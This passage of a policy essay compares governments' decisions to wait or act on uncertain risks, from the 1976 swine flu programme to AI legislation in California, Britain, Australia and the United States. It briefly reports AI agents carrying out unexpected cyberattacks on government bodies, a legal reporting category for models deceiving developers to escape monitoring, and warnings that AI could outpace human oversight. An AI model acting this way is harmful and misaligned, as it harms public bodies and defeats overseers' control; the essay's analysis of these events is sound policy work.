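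The decision not to halt the whole field looks right, given what the commission knew and what has happened since. A moratorium would have stopped a great deal of harmless work to prevent things that nobody could yet do. It is less clear that vigilance was enough, because a synthetic pathogen could cause a catastrophe without much warning, and 16 years without one are weak evidence about an event that might be expected once in a century.

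### Swine flu and Alexander's question

In 1976 the United States made the opposite mistake and acted against an epidemic that never came. In January and February, about a dozen soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new influenza virus, and one died. Up to 500 others had probably caught it without falling ill. The virus resembled the one thought to have caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed tens of millions of people. But the only human cases elsewhere were ones that doctors could trace to pigs.

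Experts who advised the Center for Disease Control (CDC) met on 10 March. Most of them privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%, but they didn't argue about these numbers at the meeting. The CDC's director, David Sencer, then wrote in a memorandum that a pandemic was a "strong possibility". He proposed making enough vaccine for the whole population and starting vaccinations before the next flu season, without waiting for another outbreak. President Ford agreed and set aside $135 million.

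Paying for the vaccine was reasonable. According to Hansen and Tickner, the 1968 pandemic killed about 33,000 Americans and cost the economy $3.9 billion. If vaccination could have prevented half the economic loss from a similar pandemic, the $135 million was worth spending as long as the chance of one was above about 7%, even without putting a price on the deaths. That threshold is well within the range the experts had in mind.

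Injecting people was a separate decision, and it could have waited. Russell Alexander, a public health professor on the panel, thought doctors should be cautious about putting foreign material into 200 million bodies. He asked at what point, given the progress of the disease and of the preparations, the government should store the vaccine instead of using it, but the panel never answered.

A serious argument against storing the vaccine was that it would take about two weeks to work, and influenza can cross a city in that time. In the 1957 pandemic, doctors had given only about a quarter of the doses before the main outbreaks began. But sceptics later claimed that states could have planned the campaign and vaccinated people within two months of a new outbreak, because the public would have cooperated once the danger was visible.

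The feared pandemic never came. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), which the next health secretary commissioned, reports that more than 40 million people received the vaccine before officials suspended the programme in December. By then, doctors had linked the vaccine to Guillain-Barré syndrome, which can cause paralysis and sometimes death. Public health authorities also lost credibility that they would need in a real pandemic.

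In the chapter *Reflections*, Neustadt and Fineberg mainly criticize Sencer for combining several decisions under one deadline, and do not blame officials for taking the threat seriously. Manufacturers had to buy eggs within about two weeks to grow the vaccine in time, but the decision on mass injections could wait longer. Neustadt and Fineberg suggest that Sencer could have prepared everything and made the injections depend on "a trigger everyone could understand", such as a second outbreak of a given size.

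The government's auditors also recommended that officials who have to act on very limited evidence set points at which to re-evaluate the programme. Neustadt and Fineberg agree but think this is not enough, because a review achieves little if nobody has written down the original assumptions. Ford had announced the programme with only one condition, that a pandemic might come. None had appeared by July, but one was still possible, so he had no obvious reason to change course.

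They therefore recommend that officials ask a version of Alexander's question before they decide: what evidence, about which things, when and why, would make them change course, and to what? Neustadt later developed the idea with the historian Ernest May in *Thinking in Time* (1986), where they called it "Alexander's question".

The question applies equally to decisions to act and to wait. In December 2018, the FAA might have answered that it would ground the 737 MAX if more than a few of 50 ordinary crews failed to control a simulated MCAS fault by the end of the month. In 1999, the Working Group might have said that it would seek reporting rules for any type of swap whose total value passed $1 trillion. The numbers are debatable, but either answer would have set a trigger for action.

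Officials often dislike giving probabilities. Neustadt and Fineberg found that doctors and scientists resented putting numbers on judgements they could not call scientific, especially in front of laypeople. It is easier for officials to say which evidence would change their minds, because they can do so without giving a probability. But nobody can list every surprise in advance, and a list that officials treat as complete could give them an excuse to ignore a danger that isn't on it.

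### Counting false alarms and late responses

Several researchers have tried to find out which error governments make more often. The best-known collection of missed dangers is the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, published in two volumes in 2001 and 2013. One case is asbestos, where a British factory inspector warned about the dust in 1898, but Britain did not ban the last common type until 1999. A chapter in the second volume concludes that governments have too often put off prevention, partly because of an alleged lack of convincing evidence.

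Every case in the first volume was a missed danger. The editors asked industry representatives for examples of precautions that had turned out to be unnecessary, but say they received no suitable ones. To fill this gap, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007) examines 88 cases that other writers had described as false alarms.

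They counted a case as genuine only if a government had taken regulatory action against a suspected risk and later evidence gave "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the risk did not exist. Only four of the 88 qualified:

- the saccharin label
- the swine flu programme
- the FDA's reluctance to allow food irradiation, which kills bacteria
- a 1971 decision to plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned

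About a third of the cases turned out to be real risks. A federal research programme found, for example, that acid rain, which critics had dismissed, had damaged sensitive mountain forests. In another third, including cancer from mobile phones, the evidence was still unsettled. Most of the others were not really regulatory mistakes. Health agencies went on recommending the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine despite some people's fears that it caused autism.

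It would be hard to draw any general lesson about regulation from these four cases. Only the saccharin label is the sort of rule that companies usually complain about. Two of the others were government programmes to vaccinate people and plant maize, and the irradiation case was a delay in approving something new.

Hansen and Tickner go further and conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced, since they are "few and far between" compared with missed dangers. Their study can't support that. It began with complaints in books and articles, many from a handful of critics of regulation, rather than a representative sample of rules. Nobody knows how many unnecessary rules went unnoticed because no one wrote about them. The *Late lessons* editors, meanwhile, were looking for warnings that governments had ignored. The difference between the two collections therefore reflects how people assembled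 them more than how often governments make each mistake.

The unsettled cases could also change the result. A third of 88 is about 29, so there were roughly 29 real risks, 29 unsettled cases and four false alarms. False alarms would make up 4 of these 62 cases (about 6%) if every unsettled case proved dangerous, and 33 (53%) if every one proved harmless. Neither extreme is likely, and governments had not regulated all of the unsettled risks, but the range is too wide to conclude that false alarms are rare.

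Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, welcomes the attempt to check the record but objects to how the study identified "real" risks. Cox argues that it sometimes treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values, or a statistical association as proof of cause. Such criteria could classify a nonexistent risk as real, which might explain why the study found so few false alarms.

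The standard of proof creates a further imbalance, because it is much harder to show that a substance is harmless than to find some evidence of harm. Hansen and Tickner mention that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classified only one substance as probably not causing cancer in humans. A harmless substance can therefore stay in the "unsettled" group for decades and never count as a false alarm. In effect, the study places the burden of proof on anyone who claims that a government overreacted.

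A fairer count would start from warnings instead of outcomes. Researchers could take every warning that one agency received in, say, 1990, record what the agency decided about each, and find out what had happened 30 years later. The count would then include successes that drew little attention as well as disasters, although researchers would still have to decide how to treat cases that were still unsettled.

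## Decisions to wait on AI and what followed

AI policy is too young for a count of that kind. Most of the important decisions to wait date from 2023 or later, so nobody knows how they will look after 30 years. But several governments have already had reason to revisit theirs. The table compares what four of them declined to do, why, what would have changed their minds, and what happened next.

| Government | Measure declined | Main reason | Condition for acting later | Later evidence | Response |
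|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, 2024 | Compulsory safeguards and audits | No study of where AI was heading | Such a study, with no result specified | Developers' tests showed growing dangers | A disclosure law |
| United Kingdom, 2023–24 | Binding duties on developers | Early rules might miss the risks and go out of date | Four general conditions | Attacks by AI agents and an official warning | No frontier AI bill yet |
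| Australia, 2025 | Compulsory guardrails for high-risk AI | Existing law might be enough | No specific trigger | An AI agent's attack on a government body | An advisory institute, announced with the decision |
| United States, 2025 | Federal duties on developers | Burden on innovation and competition with China | None | Mythos Preview's hacking ability | Voluntary reviews and a temporary block on two models |

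### California: a veto, a study and a smaller law

SB 1047 combined process measures with substantive ones. According to California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), it would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have needed safety protocols before training began, including a way to shut down the whole system. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and required them to hire outside auditors. If a model caused harm, the fine could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it, or 30% for a repeat offence.

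In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Governor Newsom (2024) disagreed that there was no problem to solve and wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He vetoed the bill because it covered only the largest models, although smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous, and because it applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone used the model in a risky setting. He also objected that the bill was "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities.

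Newsom did not define the phrase, which presumably means a study of how fast AI's abilities are growing and where they are likely to lead. But Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reports that he announced work on such an analysis with the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and other researchers alongside the veto. Few governments that decide to wait for evidence commission it the same day. He did not say what result would lead him to accept a law like SB 1047.

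Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, called the suggestion that it lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd", since leading AI researchers had helped to write it. His office also complained, in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, that Newsom's staff had not offered their criticisms while there was still time to change the text. Wiener's first reply only partly answers Newsom, because support from eminent researchers is not the same as a trajectory analysis. The complaint about timing is harder to answer, because a governor who asks for a study after the legislature has finished its work adds at least a year to the wait.

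The expert group delivered its final report in June 2025, nine months after the veto. Bommasani and colleagues took no position on any particular bill but described how the evidence had changed since SB 1047. In February 2025 Anthropic saw a "substantial probability" that its next model would need stronger protections against weapons misuse, and in May it added them. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early-warning level for cyberattacks, which meant that a revision within months might cut the resources needed for a serious attack by a factor of ten or more. OpenAI wrote in April that its models were on the cusp of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Some of this evidence had appeared since the group's March draft.

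These results showed a rough upward trend at all three companies, but they came almost entirely from the companies' own tests. Experts still disagreed widely about what they meant. Some thought the most serious harms were decades away, while others thought they could arrive within months.

Bommasani and colleagues also used the history of the internet to examine the harm that waiting can do. Researchers were calling for better computer security by the 1970s, when networks served a small and trusted community. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a program meant to count the machines online, and within a day it had compromised between 5% and 10% of them. The authorities prosecuted Morris but did not require structural changes. By the time the internet became commercial, the weaknesses were too embedded to remove easily. Bad designs can thus become entrenched, just as critics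 of early regulation warn that bad rules do. But the same open design made the internet enormously useful, so this history is not a simple argument for early rules.

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The California Governor's Office presented the law as a response to the experts' recommendations and said it filled a gap left by the federal government (*Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025).

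| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million to train | Over 10^26 operations, with heavier duties if the developer's revenue exceeds $500 million |
| Unreasonably dangerous models | No release | No restriction on release |
| Full shutdown | Developers must be able to do it | Not required |
| Outside audits | Compulsory | Optional, but large developers must disclose how far they used outside evaluators |
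| Changing which models are covered | A state board could do it by regulation | A state department advises the legislature each year |
| Largest fine | 10% of computing cost, then 30% | $1 million |

The proposed measure became more limited during the wait, even though the evidence of danger grew. This makes sense if the new evidence justified disclosure but not yet a restriction. The experts had recommended transparency and incident reporting, which are both process measures. But California has never announced that it concluded restrictions were not yet justified. In effect, it is still waiting on the strongest parts of SB 1047, and it has not said what evidence would lead it to revive them.

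The legislature also scaled back SB 53 for political reasons. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists a dozen changes meant to address opponents' concerns. These included removing mandatory audits that would have started in 2030 and reducing the largest fine from $10 million to $1 million. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the new maximum is 0.2% of a year's sales.

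Newsom's objection to size thresholds has held up fairly well. Within months, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 showed that developers could reach a given level of performance with less computing power. Yet SB 53 keeps the 10^26 threshold and adds a revenue test, so it probably misses even more of the small, specialised models that worried him. Missing them matters less because SB 53 only requires disclosure. But its threshold is also harder to change than the one in SB 1047, the bill Newsom rejected as insufficiently adaptable. SB 1047's board could have changed the threshold itself, whereas under SB 53 the legislature must pass an amendment.

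How much SB 53 will add to the evidence depends on which incidents it requires companies to report. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model must be reported only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring can count even if nobody is hurt, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and materially raises the risk of catastrophe. Companies therefore don't have to report most near misses. An AI agent that broke into a government website without injuring anybody would probably not qualify.

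Developers must report qualifying incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Johnson (2025), a reporter at the news site CalMatters, notes that the state's public summaries start only in 2027 and will be anonymous, so readers won't learn which models were involved. Large developers must also send officials confidential summaries, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from models used inside the company.

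The best argument for the veto of SB 1047 is that it led to SB 53, a law that lasted and spread. The state Senate passed an earlier version of SB 53 by 37 votes to 0, and Anthropic supported the bill. New York then enacted a similar law, and Illinois approved one that requires outside evaluation. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of state and foreign rules, finds that the heaviest state proposals failed while more modest ones became law. SB 1047 might have tied developers to the safety practices of 2024 and provoked Congress into overriding it. No catastrophe that SB 1047 would have prevented is known to have happened during the extra year.

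But California went a year without even the disclosure rules, which hardly anyone thought needed a trajectory analysis. Newsom could have asked the legislature for those rules at once and waited for the study only on the restrictions. The developers chose to publish their warnings of early 2025, and the state would have had no right to see them if they hadn't.

### The United Kingdom: four conditions and no bill

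Britain came closer than California to saying what would end its wait. In a March 2023 white paper, the Conservative government asked existing regulators to apply a set of general principles to AI, without new legal duties. In February 2024 it added that binding rules introduced too soon could fail to address the risks, quickly go out of date or stifle innovation. But it expected every country to need legislation eventually, and it described when it would consider legislating. The table compares its conditions, in paraphrase, with the evidence available by the end of November 2026.

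| Condition set in 2024 | Evidence by late 2026 | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Existing protections are no longer adequate | The AI Security Institute warned that AI could outpace human oversight | Probably |
| The government cannot rely on every relevant company to follow voluntary measures | Companies may refuse tests or keep incidents to themselves | Unclear, since a company that may refuse has not necessarily done so |
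| Existing legal powers cannot deal with the risk | Britain has no general power to demand access to a model or halt its release | Largely |
| A targeted measure is available | California and the EU already require incident reports | Yes, for process measures |

These conditions were useful because they covered the weakness of existing law as well as the danger itself. But they were too vague to work as triggers, since "adequate" could mean almost anything, and nobody was required to check them on any set date.

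The Labour party won the July 2024 election after promising binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful models. More than two years later, the government still had not introduced a bill, as Heaton (2026) noted in *Parliament says UK AI rules are not fit for purpose*. This delay is hard to describe as a decision that legislation was not yet warranted, because ministers had said that it was. It looks more like the US finding that protecting a species is "warranted but precluded", except that ministers did not have to explain each year what was taking priority.

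In September 2026, the AI minister, Narayan, told an audience at the Labour conference that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far beyond human abilities (Breese, 2026, *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety*). He argued that the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law made it illegal to develop a leading language model there. So, he said, he was not going to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

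The legal part of this argument is weak. John Buyers, a lawyer whom Breese interviewed, thought Narayan was overstating the position. A developer who trains a model on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the copyright owners, which is different from a ban. The courts have not settled the question. When the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, it dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain.

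The physical obstacle may not last. Narayan put Britain's data centre capacity at about 1.4 gigawatts, but his own government had estimated 1.6 for autumn 2024, and forecasts for 2030 range from 3.3 to 6.3 gigawatts. Narayan also wants Britain to build more capacity so it can develop its own advanced AI.

A larger problem is that people in Britain can be harmed by models built elsewhere. In 2026 AI agents made by American companies carried out unexpected cyberattacks on government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada, and a shortage of British data centres would not have stopped any of these attacks.

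Two parliamentary committees disagreed with the minister that autumn. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September, called for an AI bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses. Its evidence concerned harm already happening, such as sexualised deepfakes, and software that profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people. Assessing these cases did not require a forecast of future capabilities. The committee complained that the law is patchy and that no single body coordinates it, so victims may get no redress.

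The second inquiry was about frontier models. On 13 October MPs heard former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic explain why they had left over safety concerns, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). They then put that evidence to current representatives of the large developers. The committee published its first report 36 days later, on 18 November. NTIA had taken nine months to review open weights, and the committee's shorter timetable is evidence that a public body can work closer to the speed of AI development if it wants to.

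The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in British law. The first is that nobody has defined which harms are acceptable or which risk thresholds matter. Others include the lack of compulsory incident reporting, a power to halt a model's deployment, and stronger safeguards for irreversible releases. The committee recommends combining targeted rules, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international agreement.

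MPs on the committee also gave some of the best arguments for having waited. They called the AI Security Institute's work invaluable and acknowledged that voluntary cooperation had made it possible. If the government had started with compulsion in 2023, before it had any specialists, it might have met legal objections and learned very little. The MPs also noted that American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models, outside Britain's jurisdiction. A British law could still set conditions for selling a model in Britain, but it could not stop a company abroad from training one or publishing its weights.

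The government has sounded more worried in its later replies but not much more specific. In a letter to the committee's chair on 23 September, Narayan (2026) promised to keep "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". That commits the government to nothing, because ministers could say the same whether they were about to legislate or never would. He went further in his October statement on cyber defences, but did not say what would lead to a frontier AI bill.

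On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told senior MPs that he wanted to draw "a line in the sand". *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) gives the transcript. Burnham read from a letter in which the AI Security Institute reported evidence that companies were speeding up AI development by using AI to build their next models. The institute was highly uncertain but believed that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. Burnham added that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

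If that is right, November's figure was more than six times the recent monthly average. Some of the increase may reflect greater attention, since people who have been reading about AI attacks are more likely to recognise and report one. The institute's letter is far from conclusive proof, but it would easily meet a standard of "reasonable grounds for concern". The government published the letter, so critics can examine the evidence.

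Burnham set out four principles. People must be able to control AI, developers must be open about risks and report incidents rapidly, independent experts must be able to check their work, and AI should serve good ends. He offered them to start an international conversation before Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 group of large economies. He also wrote to the MPs the same day, in *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI* (Burnham, 2026). A formal reply to *Guardrails for growth* would normally follow in January 2027, within two months of its publication.

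An international agreement would address the problem of jurisdiction far better than a British law could. But Britain can require incident reports from companies that do business there without one, and Burnham's second principle already supports such a requirement. Under the government's own 2024 conditions, little justification remained by November 2026 for delaying process measures. The case for delaying restrictions was stronger, because it was less clear which restriction would be both targeted and effective.

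### Australia: relying on the law it had

In September 2024 the Australian government proposed ten compulsory guardrails, including testing, human oversight and record-keeping, for high-risk AI and the most capable general-purpose models. In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, recommended pausing the guardrails until officials had checked existing laws for gaps. That December the government dropped the guardrails in its National AI Plan and chose to rely on existing laws and a new AI Safety Institute, which would monitor risks and advise regulators.

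There are good arguments for the Productivity Commission's approach. Fraud, discrimination and unsafe products were already illegal in Australia, and a second set of rules could add cost without adding protection. Looking for gaps in existing law is also easier than forecasting AI. Europe's experience gave the government another reason for caution. The EU had legislated in 2024, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing many of the duties on high-risk systems by up to 16 months, partly because the technical standards companies needed were not ready. Businesses that had prepared early for the original date had spent money on rules that were still changing.

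Australia did things in an odd order. It dropped the guardrails without setting a specific trigger for bringing them back, even though the pause was meant to find out whether the law had gaps.

One possible gap in the law appeared in 2026, when an OpenAI agent attacked an Australian government body. James Arnott, a lawyer Breese quotes, said that AI agents apparently cannot be held liable for fraud under English law, which resembles Australia's in many ways. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, argued that the companies that develop and deploy an agent must be held responsible, because only they could have changed the outcome. An Australian court might reach that result under existing law. If it doesn't, the government will have found the kind of gap the Productivity Commission wanted it to look for.

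No one can say whether the guardrails would have prevented the attack. Compulsory testing might have revealed the agent's behaviour, or the agent might have behaved well in the tests. Record-keeping would at least have made it easier to establish what went wrong.

### The United States: from hands off to a sudden block

The federal government went further than waiting in 2025. In January, President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order, ending a requirement that developers of the largest models report their safety tests. The new administration then tried to stop the states from acting. Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws but dropped it. In December, according to CSIS, Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge such laws in court and outlined limits on federal money for states whose rules the administration considered onerous. In March 2026, the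 White House asked Congress to override such rules.

A reasonable argument for one national law is that 50 different ones would burden small companies most. But a government that prevents others from acting needs more confidence than one that only waits. If the states keep their powers, a mistaken federal decision affects only federal policy. The attempt to override the states resembled Congress's decision in 2000 to exempt most swaps from regulation, which left officials unable to respond when the market changed.

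The administration's main reasons were that regulation would slow innovation and help China catch up. Neither is a finding that AI's risks were small, and the administration did not say what evidence would change its mind. Its AI Action Plan still called for constant vigilance and for government testing of national security risks.

Mythos Preview's hacking ability changed the administration's mind in April 2026. Bhutia, in *Why the Hands-Off Approach to AI Regulation Is Ending*, also mentions fears about OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Cyber. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said that the White House was studying an order under which companies would release such models only "after they've been proven safe". The order would have reversed the burden of proof and set a very demanding standard, weeks after a policy that did not require developers to prove anything.

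The June order was much milder because it left the reviews voluntary. The federal testing centre, CAISI, added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to those it already had with Anthropic and OpenAI.

On 12 June, however, the government used its export control powers against Anthropic. CSIS describes a directive that blocked people who were not US citizens from using Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's two most advanced models. Lawfare reported in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) that the Commerce Department had forced the company to withdraw both. Both accounts could be true if Anthropic could not reliably check its users' citizenship. The models returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's phrase "de facto AI model licensing system" is fair,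 since a company can hardly treat a review as optional if the government can take its product off the market.

Much of the evidence behind the change of mood was public, because Anthropic had announced what Mythos could do. The block itself is much harder to judge, because outsiders would need to know what the Commerce Department thought foreign users could do with the models in June, and why the danger had become acceptable by July. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026) that officials were also still keeping the details of the review scheme secret.

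Supporters of the 2025 approach can point out that the early warning arrived without any new law. Anthropic tested its own model, told the public and restricted access, and CAISI already had an agreement with the company. Rules written in early 2025 might have focused on biological weapons or the computing power used in training, and handled a model capable of hacking badly. American developers also kept their lead, which gave Washington more influence over the first such model than it would have had over a Chinese one.

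This defence depends too heavily on what one company chose to do. A less careful developer could have released a similar model to everyone, and no federal rule required it to warn officials first. Citizenship was also a crude basis for a restriction, because it would exclude a security team at a British hospital but not an American criminal.

A trigger could have given officials a better option. In 2025, the government could have announced that any developer whose model could find and exploit serious flaws in major operating systems without help would have to notify CAISI and limit early access to approved defenders of any nationality. The policy would have placed almost no burden on developers until April 2026. Anthropic would have known what the government expected before finishing the model, and the Commerce Department would have had a prepared response that did not require cutting off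 everyone's access to the models for 19 days.
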